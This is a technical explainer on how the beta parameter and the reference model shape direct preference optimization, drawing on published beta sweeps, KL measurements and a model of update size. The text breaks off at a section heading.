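# KL strength, beta and the choice of reference model in direct preference optimization

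## What beta and the reference model do in the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the judgments, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high reward. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the judgments, with a loss similar to those used in ordinary classification. Besides the data, the developer must also supply a number called beta and a second language model called the reference model.

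Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). Its log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which can easily be −100 or lower for a paragraph of text.

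The policy usually starts as an SFT model, meaning a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and a frozen copy of that SFT model serves as the reference. Ideally, the responses in the preference pairs are sampled from the reference model, but developers reuse public datasets whose responses match it less closely. For their summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs from a different, similarly trained SFT model. For a dialogue dataset with no SFT model available, they made a reference by fine-tuning a base model on only the preferred responses, so that it would give those responses a reasonable probability.

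### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The theory behind DPO measures the distance between policy and reference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be computed in two directions. The reverse KL is the average log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, over responses sampled from the policy. The forward KL is the average log of the inverse ratio, over responses sampled from the reference. The two can differ a lot. If the reference gives two possible responses 50% each and the policy gives them 99% and 1%, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy drops the second response entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. A penalty on reverse KL therefore stays fairly small even when the policy abandons some of what the reference would have written.

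DPO starts from the RLHF objective, which uses the reverse direction:

`maximize: expected reward r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference)`

Here x is the prompt and y a response sampled from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The objective has an exact solution:

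`policy(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)`

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards higher-reward responses, and a smaller beta shifts them further. If one response has a reward one unit higher than another, its odds against the other are about 2.7 times what they are under the reference model at beta 1, and about 22,000 times at beta 0.1. As beta approaches infinity, the best policy approaches the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) accordingly lists beta as infinity for the SFT model before any DPO training.

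The KL term can be written as an average log ratio, which puts the reward and penalty under one average over policy samples. The objective then equals minus beta times the divergence between the policy and the tilted distribution, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, which gives the solution above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = beta × log(policy/reference) + beta × log Z(x), where policy is the optimal policy. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that one response beats another the sigmoid of their difference in reward, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO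 then replaces the optimal policy with the policy being trained and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices.

The resulting loss is easiest to read in the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The policy gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy. The reference gap is the same difference under the reference model. The margin, Delta, is the policy gap minus the reference gap. For one pair,

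`loss = −log sigmoid(beta × Delta)`

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Since the reference model is frozen, all that it contributes to the loss is one number per pair, the reference gap. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out that developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and so cut peak memory by half.

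Kruzhilov notes that the Bradley–Terry model can include a scale for annotator noise, which the usual derivation sets to one. If that scale is left free, the beta in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by the noise scale, and preference data cannot separate the two. Calling beta "the KL coefficient" therefore depends on a convention about the units of reward.

### Reading the gradient

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

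`gradient = −beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta)`

The minus sign means that gradient descent raises Delta. Because the reference is frozen, only the policy can change Delta, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor beta in front multiplies the gradient from every pair, so changing beta also changes the size of each update.

The sigmoid is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the policy already orders the pair, compared with the reference. It is one half at Delta = 0, approaches 1 as beta times Delta becomes very negative, and approaches 0 as beta times Delta grows. Rafailov and colleagues express the same weight through the implicit reward, which is beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probability for a response. A pair gets more weight when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. They report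 that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

A pair's weight in the gradient falls to a tenth of its starting value when beta times the margin Delta reaches about 2.9. That takes a margin of 2.9 at beta 1, 29 at beta 0.1 and 294 at beta 0.01. The loss restrains the policy by reducing this weight as the margin grows, and a small beta lets a pair keep moving the policy until the margin is much larger.

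The reference gap sets the point from which that distance is measured. When training starts from the reference model, every pair begins at Delta = 0, whichever response the reference favors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that without the reference correction, a preference loss could reward responses that were already likely before training.

### One pair in numbers

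Suppose that both responses in a pair are 80 tokens long and that the log-probabilities, partway through training, are as follows.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −116 | −4 |
| Policy | −121 | −122 | +1 |

The reference favors the rejected response by 4 nats, or odds of about 55 to 1. The policy now favors the preferred response by 1 nat. The margin is 1 − (−4) = 5, and beta does not enter into it. Beta matters for everything computed from it:

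| Beta | Beta × Delta | Implied chance that the preferred response wins | Loss | Gradient | Share of starting pull left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.668 | −0.0049 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | −0.0378 | 76% |
| 1 | 5 | 99% | 0.007 | −0.0067 | 1% |

At the start of training, the loss is 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) at all three settings, and the gradients are −0.005, −0.05 and −0.5 for betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. When the margin reaches 5, the loss is close to zero at beta 1 but has barely fallen at beta 0.01, and the gradient is now largest in magnitude at beta 0.1. The loss column evaluates the same policy at three betas, so a lower loss at a larger beta is not evidence of a better model.

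The preferred response in this example is slightly less likely under the policy than under the reference (−121 against −120). The margin grew because the rejected response's likelihood fell by more. The loss can also fall while the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. If the policy gap had reached only −2, the margin would be +2 and the implicit reward would rank the pair correctly, but the policy would still give the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Liu, Liu and Cohan point out this discrepancy between ranking by implicit reward and ranking by the policy's own probabilities.

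### Why the divergence needs its own measurement

The reverse KL is an average over responses sampled from the policy. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of two fixed responses from a dataset, so computing it requires no sampling. The derivation uses the KL term to find the form of the optimal policy, and after the substitution only the reference gap and beta remain from that term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model, and Kruzhilov writes that DPO has no explicit KL term.

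Subtracting 100 from both of the policy's log-probabilities in the example pair makes them −221 and −222. The margin is still 5, so the loss is unchanged at every beta. But both responses are now far less likely under the policy, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on where that probability went.

Lambert makes the stronger claim that beta sets the KL distance explicitly, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that beta. This describes the nominal regularization, the penalty that beta stands for in the derivation. The claim is about the optimum, whereas a real training run has limited data and stops after a limited number of steps. Even at the optimum, beta is better thought of as the weight of the KL penalty than as a distance. If annotators would choose the preferred response 95% of the time, the best-fitting margin at beta 0.1 is about 29, but if they would choose it 60%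 of the time, the margin is about 4. With the same beta, the policy therefore moves much further from the reference when the preferences are more decisive. The realized regularization, meaning the divergence of the trained model, has to be measured.

The standard way to measure the KL follows its definition: sample responses from the trained policy on prompts it did not train on, compute each response's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and average the differences. Kruzhilov uses 256 validation prompts with eight samples each, about two thousand responses per estimate. He calls the result "forward KL", but because the samples come from the policy, it is usually called reverse KL, the same divergence as in the objective. In a task of writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues recorded each policy's average reward and KL from the reference every 100 training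 steps. For DPO, they ran beta at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

Every DPO run computes log ratios on the training pairs, but their average does not estimate the KL divergence, because the dataset's responses are not samples from the policy. In the example, the log ratios are −1 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one. Their average is −3.5, and a KL divergence can never be negative.

Even with proper samples, KL estimates are noisy. Liu, Liu and Cohan, who considered KL as a way to judge how similar two models are, call it hard to estimate because the space of possible responses is so large and the variance so high. One way to reduce the noise is to use the k3 estimator at each token. It averages u − log u − 1, where u is the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Each term is zero or positive, unlike a raw log ratio. The average of u under the policy is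 exactly 1, so the added u − 1 averages to zero and the estimate stays centered on the true KL at that position. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which studies KL penalties in reinforcement learning for language models, states that the token must come from the policy for this to hold. It also warns that an unbiased value does not make k3 a correct penalty in a loss, since each token also changes the KL at later positions.

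Published KL figures are either per sequence, which sums the divergence over a whole response, or per token, which divides that sum by the response's length. A KL of 0.1 nats per token is 30 nats over a 300-token response. Per-sequence figures also grow when training makes responses longer, so comparing two papers requires knowing the unit and preferably the response lengths.

### Conflicting descriptions of beta, and a change of scale

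Authors describe the effect of a larger beta in opposite ways. Most say it holds the policy closer to the reference. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant with token weights, describes it this way and gives about 0.1 as common practice. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, uses the opposite wording and calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure". *SP^2DPO* (2026), which assigns each pair its own beta, likewise associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference.

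The descriptions of beta as pressure and as restraint both have a basis in the gradient. The beta in front of the sigmoid makes the gradient larger, and at the start of training that is beta's only effect. The beta inside the sigmoid makes the gradient fade sooner. Only the restraint description agrees with the derivation, where beta multiplies the KL penalty. Pollanen states that common derivations make beta inversely related to the strength of staying close to the reference. This is backwards, though his measurements do not depend on how beta is described. When comparing papers, it helps to translate "high pressure" into "large beta" before drawing any conclusion about KL.

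The appropriate scale for beta depends on whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and these values apply to summed log-probabilities. Some methods average instead; Liu, Liu and Cohan mention that SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, relies on length normalization. Averaging shrinks the margin, so beta must be larger to produce the same loss. In the example, where each response has 80 tokens, a summed margin of 5 becomes 0.0625, and beta must rise from 0.1 to 8. For 300-token responses, it must rise to 30. Using a beta of 0.1 with an averaged loss on the 80-token pair would be equivalent to using about 0.001 with a summed loss.

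This conversion is exact only when the two responses are equally long. Suppose the preferred response has 40 tokens and a log ratio of −3, and the rejected one has 160 tokens and a log ratio of −6. The summed margin is +3, so the summed loss treats the pair as correctly ordered. The per-token log ratios are −0.075 and −0.0375, which makes the averaged margin negative, so the averaged loss treats the same pair as wrongly ordered. Changing beta can't fix this, because beta scales the margin without changing its sign.

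## Sweeping beta on Mistral 7B and Tulu 2

Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default, with summed log-probabilities, and the developers of the influential open models Zephyr and Tulu 2 kept that value. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2024, in the first part of their study of reference policies, by training the same models several times and changing only beta between runs.

The sweep started from two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters each. One is the SFT stage of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and the other is Tulu 2's fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. Each starting model was also the reference for its own runs. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs of responses with quality scores from GPT-4. Every run followed Zephyr's recipe of three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 pairs.

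The main score comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 804 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own. Liu and colleagues report the length-controlled version, which estimates how much the judge favors long responses and subtracts that effect. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT model) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
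| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models scored highest with beta well below 0.1, but small further reductions lowered their scores. Tulu 2 peaked at 0.02, scored lower than its own SFT model at 0.01, and stopped producing usable text at 0.005. Mistral still beat its SFT model at 0.005, though by less than at any other setting.

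Some of the smaller differences could be noise. If each of the 804 comparisons were a plain win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for a score near 16 and about 1.1 for a score near 10. Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are therefore indistinguishable, and Tulu 2's gain from a smaller beta (9.38 to 10.46) is about one standard error. Tulu 2's collapse is much harder to attribute to chance.

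The choice of beta also affected how DPO compared with other methods. ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. That is higher than the 13.42 scored by the released Zephyr model, which was trained with a beta of 0.1, but lower than the score of Zephyr's starting model after DPO with a beta of 0.01.

### Ranking accuracy and token shifts

To find out why the results were so sensitive, Liu and colleagues checked how often the trained models correctly ranked pairs from UltraFeedback's validation set, both by the policy's own probabilities and by the implicit reward.

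| Beta | Mistral, policy | Tulu 2, policy | Mistral, implicit reward | Tulu 2, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 43.5% | 43.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 53.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The implicit reward ranks about three-quarters of pairs correctly at every beta. The policy's own ranking accuracy starts below 50%, perhaps because longer responses have lower summed log-probabilities. It improves steadily as beta falls, but is still slightly below 50% at a beta of 0.1.

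The DPO gradient explains this pattern. A small beta lets the policy overturn the reference model's strong preferences. Suppose the reference gap of a pair is −40, so the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds 40. At beta 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient has by then fallen to about 4% of its starting value, so the pair barely affects training. At beta 0.01, 80% of the weight remains.

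Tulu 2 reached its highest policy accuracy, 68%, at a beta of 0.005, but its output was degenerate. Both accuracy measures use fixed responses from the dataset, so a model can rank those responses well and still generate nonsense.

For each token in the Mistral model's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues also averaged the log ratio of policy to reference probability over the validation data. Most tokens became somewhat less likely after DPO, but a small fraction changed drastically, and that fraction grew as beta fell. An average log ratio of −10, for example, means a token became about 22,000 times less likely.

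Among the ten most affected tokens that appear at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token had the largest drop in probability, and the drop was larger at smaller betas. A model ends its response by generating this token, so making it less likely produces longer responses. The Mistral model's average response was 75% longer after DPO at beta 0.01 than before. Length control should keep the extra length from inflating the AlpacaEval score, although the correction is a statistical estimate.

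A penalty on reverse KL does little to prevent such a shift. Suppose the reference model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 90% at some position, and the policy makes it 22,000 times less likely while keeping the relative probabilities of the other tokens the same. The reverse KL at that position is only about 2.3 nats, because the policy almost never samples the end-of-sequence token there. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole sequences doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens, and they suggest that these changes partly explain why a small beta makes training unstable.

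These results are from 2024 and cover only small models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. A run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar trend. The study used an automated judge and no human evaluation.

### Beta in published training recipes

Zephyr and Tulu 2 are now mainly of historical interest. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about that fall. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were among the models that followed.

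The effective beta in open recipes fell after 2023. The configured value rose fiftyfold, to 5, but mostly because the units changed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives a beta of 5 for its 7B and 32B reasoning models and its 7B chat model. Their loss averages log-probabilities over tokens. For two responses of 300 tokens each, a beta of 5 in this loss equals a beta of about 0.017 in a loss that sums log-probabilities instead, which lies between the two best settings in the sweep by Liu and colleagues. For 500-token responses, it equals 0.01.

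The value 5 has spread mostly because later projects copied it from earlier ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, adopts the settings of Tulu 3, the successor to Tulu 2, for two of its models. It uses a beta of 5 with the length-normalized loss for seven of its eight models and 0.5 for the eighth, OLMo 2 1B. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses 5 when it trains OLMo 2 7B. The Olmo 3 developers swept the learning rate and the amount of preference data but kept beta fixed, so their report has no evidence on whether 5 was the best choice.

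*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, does publish its sweeps. For the standard summed loss, the developers trained an 8B model with 60 combinations of beta (0.01 to 1.0), learning rate and batch size, and averaged 16 benchmarks. None of the ten best runs had a beta of 0.5 or more. The averages of those ten lay within half a point of each other, but the individual benchmarks did not agree. Three of them used the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and batch size (512) and differed only in beta:

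| | SFT model | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 5.1 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 60.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 54.1 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.5 |

Choosing beta by AlpacaEval alone would lead to 0.01, which scores more than three points below the SFT model on both IFEval and BBH. Liu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval when they found that small betas are better. The Apertus runs used a different judge, so the scores are not comparable, but they suggest that another benchmark could have changed the best beta in the 2024 study as well.

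The Apertus developers ran a second grid with the length-normalized loss. For each beta, the best run's gain over the SFT model was 4.1 points at 5, 5.5 at 25, 4.4 at 50 and 3.2 at 100. They chose 25, which for 300-token responses is equivalent to a beta of 0.083 with summed log-probabilities. They ran these grids on an SFT checkpoint from the previous Apertus release and used the result for the new 70B model without repeating the search.

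Apertus 1.5 also uses online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a judge picks the best and worst to form each pair. The final beta for this online stage is 0.1. In a trial on the older 70B model, that beta with the 8B model's learning rate cut the average response from 280 to 160 tokens, so a poor setting can evidently shorten responses as well as lengthen them. The trial also pushed coding and mathematics performance below the SFT model's. A lower learning rate and a beta of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided the damage.

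Sweeps on other tasks have pointed to very different values:

- In online DPO, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested five betas from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest gave the highest "gold" rating, a measure of quality separate from the training reward, so the best value may be smaller still.
- *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, from producing 1,000 overused words and phrases. At beta 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but DPO suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At 0.3 and below, quality fell markedly.
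- *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to detect paraphrases. A beta of 0.2 worked best, though the differences were modest.

A beta that works for one model can also fail on a larger one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which trained Llama models on a dataset of human preferences, used a beta of 0.05 for the 8B model. In one of the experiments with the 70B model, responses at that setting trailed off into counting or endless repetition, and the researchers raised beta to 0.2.

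Researchers who propose new methods often use DPO as a baseline, but they choose its beta in different ways. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched three values for each model, from 0.01 to 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.03 to 0.3 for two others. *GAW-PO* set beta to 0.1 for its DPO baseline. ORPO's apparent advantage over DPO disappeared once Liu and colleagues tuned beta, so a win over a baseline with a single fixed beta is weak evidence for a new method.

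### Path dependence and the claim of phase transitions

A coarse sweep could miss a narrow range of beta in which a model behaves differently. Pollanen looked for such ranges by testing 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1, spaced most closely around 0.01. He trained three 7B base models (Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5) for 200 steps on batches of four pairs, restarting from the base model for each beta. He used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

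Pollanen used 14 probes instead of scoring generated text. Each probe tests whether the model gives a correct answer a higher probability per token than an incorrect one. Logic and arithmetic had three probes each, output format had four, and negation and sycophancy (agreeing with false claims) had two each.

His central finding is that Mistral's average on the three logic probes was negative at most betas but positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, a range he calls the "logic-positive pocket". He describes the change as a phase transition, which by his definition requires a qualitative change over a narrow range of beta, high sensitivity to the random seed near the boundary, and a final state that depends on the path of training.

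The results vary with the seed, which undermines the evidence for an abrupt change. At beta settings from 0.006 to 0.015, the logic averages were −0.23, +0.16, −0.06, +0.04, +0.15 and −0.04. Across five seeds at beta 0.006, this average had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. Four of the five steps between neighboring settings are no more than twice that standard deviation, and the sweep has only one run per setting. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can flip between seeds inside the pocket.

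The individual probes make the pocket look even less like a change in reasoning ability. One syllogism had a positive margin at every beta, the other only at 0.001, and the ordering probe at none. Mistral therefore got the same single probe right inside the pocket as outside it, except at 0.001, where it got two right. The average crossed zero because the sizes of the three margins shifted slightly. The claim that benchmarks hide a loss of reasoning has a similar weakness. Pollanen notes that GSM8K accuracy peaked at beta 0.02 while the logic average was "strongly negative", but his table gives that average as −0.02.

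The other two models showed no comparable transition. Llama 2's logic average stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly. Across the 13 settings, Llama 2's logic score tended to be lower when the preference margin at the end of training was larger (a correlation of −0.91). The same correlation was +0.27 for Mistral, so the relationship isn't general, but the Llama 2 result is a reason not to choose beta by the training margin alone.

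To test path dependence, Pollanen trained Mistral in two ways that ended at the same beta, with five seeds each:

| Training | Logic | Format | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps at 0.01 | +0.29 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
| 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 steps at 0.01 | −0.12 | −1.02 | −1.71 |
| p-value (paired t-test) | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.109 |

He interprets the lower scores in the second row as hysteresis, meaning that training at a larger beta does damage that later lowering beta does not undo. However, the second group trained for twice as many steps. Without a group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier, larger beta from the effect of longer training. The statistical evidence is also weak. Neither of the smaller p-values remains significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, and a rank-based test of the logic result gave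 a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

Mistral's sycophancy scores also show how much single runs vary. After 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, the score was +1.25 in the main sweep, but the five-seed average for the same training was −0.75. Pollanen's advice to run at least three seeds near any apparent peak has better support than the phase transition.

Pollanen uses "pressure" for a larger beta, but in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), stronger "preference pressure" means a smaller beta, because the paper reports the reciprocal of beta. For that paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was trained at betas from 2 down to 0.05.

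### What a sweep leaves open when other settings are fixed

The sweep by Liu and colleagues shows that, under Zephyr's recipe, the choice of beta made a large difference and 0.1 was probably not the best value. They did not measure the trained models' KL divergence, so the sweep does not show that it caused the difference. Beta also scales each update, so the models may also have differed in how fast they learned.

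The length of training matters too, because a setting that fails at the end of a run may have worked earlier. *GroupDPO* (2026) extends DPO to groups of responses. One of its variants, applied to Olmo 3 7B at beta 2, averaged 42.9 on mathematics benchmarks after 300 steps but only 2.1 after 1,139. With a likelihood term added to the loss and the same beta, the average at step 1,139 was 51.5. Anyone comparing only final checkpoints would have attributed the failure to beta 2, although stopping earlier or adding the likelihood term could have prevented it.

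Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing each run's checkpoint by its validation loss, whereas Zephyr's developers used the last checkpoint. But Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that a low validation loss is a poor guide to quality. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying beta and the learning rate together, and evaluated them on 11 benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration in the grid and 1 the worst, the configuration with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53.

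Even among runs with the same beta, whose losses are comparable, the correlation between a lower loss and better benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to +0.67 depending on model size. The implicit reward's accuracy on the training pairs was no more reliable across models. It predicted how the runs ranked on the benchmarks almost perfectly for the two smallest models but was nearly useless or misleading for the other three.

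The best beta also depended on the dataset. On Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which has about 259,000 pairs, a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall result for all five model sizes. On UltraFeedback, 0.04 was best for every size except the smallest. For the 8B and 14B models, the configuration that was best on Dolci was the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. Both betas lie at an edge of the grid shared by the two datasets, so the true optima may be outside it. Each configuration also had only one training seed.

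The UltraFeedback result seems to conflict with the 2024 sweep, where betas of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best on the same dataset. The number of updates may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs in small batches, about 6,000 updates. Mahadik and colleagues made a single pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128, which took 469 updates, while their pass over Dolci took 2,031. In these three cases, the best beta was smaller when training took more updates, but the models, learning rates and benchmarks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

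Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching beta and the learning rate together on the model and dataset the developer intends to use. Some configurations can be stopped early, because about 30% of the way through training on Dolci, the ranking of configurations already had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

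## How beta also changes the size of each update

At the start of DPO training, when every margin is zero, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude beta/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, so a tenfold smaller beta makes the first update ten times smaller. According to the derivation, a smaller beta lets the policy end up further from the reference. But it also makes the policy move more slowly, so training may end before the policy gets that far.

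Kruzhilov's contribution is to measure beta's effect on update size and trace its consequences for the KL divergence. He also shows that the factor of beta appears for any smooth model of annotator noise, including the Gaussian one. His claim that earlier work had not isolated the effect is too strong. Months before, *SP^2DPO* had split the gradient into a "scale" factor and a "saturation" factor, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) had shown the same double effect for a length-normalized loss. IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, has the opposite problem. Its starting gradient is 1/beta, so a smaller beta makes the first updates larger.

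Descriptions of beta in software also conflict. A comment in the code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO says beta controls the strength of the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, says it controls "the strength of the preference signal".

### The sweep on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on about 36,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. He used SGD with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 24 pairs and six epochs, and trained LoRA weights instead of the whole model. Between runs he changed only beta and the random seed. The average gradient at the first logged step was proportional to beta, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range of beta from 0.0005 to 0.01.

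The final KL divergence rose from 0.04 nats per token at beta 0.0005 to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.83 at 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. If beta only set the strength of a KL penalty, divergence would have fallen steadily as beta rose. Divergence in the 0.002 run overtook that in the 0.01 run only after the third epoch, so their order would have been reversed in a shorter experiment.

### A model of where training stops

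Kruzhilov explains the hump with a model of a single pair. Suppose that updates become negligible once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance, tau. This number stands for several things at once: the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the end of training. Progress on the pair stops when

`beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta) = tau`

Since sigmoid(−z) is 1/(1 + e^z), this rearranges to e^(beta × Delta) = beta/tau − 1, which gives

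`Delta = (1/beta) × log(beta/tau − 1)`

The result is positive only if beta is larger than 2 tau. Below that, the starting gradient of beta/2 is already under the tolerance, so the predicted movement is zero. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, the stopping margin rises steeply with beta, because the gradient starts above the tolerance and the pair can move before training stops. The margin peaks at a beta of about 4.6 tau. After that, the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the shrinking 1/beta, so a larger beta again keeps the policy closer to the reference.

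With tau at 0.0006, the dead zone ends at beta 0.0012 and the peak is near beta 0.0028, with a margin of about 464. The table compares the model's predictions with what Kruzhilov measured on validation pairs, at the epoch where each run ranked those pairs best. He did not run beta 0.1.

| Beta | Predicted stopping margin | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
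| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 51 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The model reproduces the overall shape of a rise, a peak and a long decline. But Kruzhilov estimated tau from this same sweep, so the location of the peak is not a prediction. The measured mean margins are also far below the predicted margins, mostly around a third of their size. He points out that the formula gives an upper limit for a single pair, whereas the pairs in the validation set differ widely. At beta 0.0025, the mean margin was 152 but the 95th percentile was 708.

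The dead zone is the weakest part of the model. The model predicts no movement at beta 0.001, but the policy ended further from the reference there than at beta 0.02 (0.35 against 0.29 nats per token). The margin is also a poor substitute for the KL divergence. The run at beta 0.001 had almost the same mean margin as the run at beta 0.04, but nearly three times the KL.

A simpler explanation for the two runs in the dead zone, which doesn't require a tolerance, is that they trained slowly. If the loss gradient had kept its starting strength throughout, the final margin would be the product of beta/2, the sum of the learning rates over all steps (0.91 in this sweep) and the squared length of the margin's own gradient (about 250², by Kruzhilov's estimate). This product is 14 at beta 0.0005 and 28 at beta 0.001, close to the measured means of 16 and 28. The agreement may be partly luck, because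 the 250 is an average over batches and, in Kruzhilov's logs at larger betas, it grows during training.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved the equation for a single pair's margin over time, also without a tolerance. For a margin that starts at zero, the solution is

`e^(beta × Delta) + beta × Delta = beta² × t + 1`

where t is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. After long training, Delta is approximately (1/beta) × log(beta² × t), which grows ever more slowly but never stops.

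At a fixed t, the margin also rises and then falls as beta increases. For very small betas, it is about beta × t/2. It peaks where beta × Delta equals 2, at a beta of about 2.9/√t. Training four times as long therefore halves the beta at which the policy moves furthest. A beta tuned in a short SGD run can be below the peak in that run but above it in a longer one.

When annotators flip a fraction p of the labels at random, the margin settles at a finite value, which Xu and colleagues show is (1/beta) × log((1 − p)/p), or about 29 at beta 0.1 with 5% of labels flipped. This value rises steadily as beta falls, so with enough training a smaller beta does take the policy further from the reference, as the derivation of DPO implies. The hump appears when training stops before the margin has settled.

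### Equal losses from different policies

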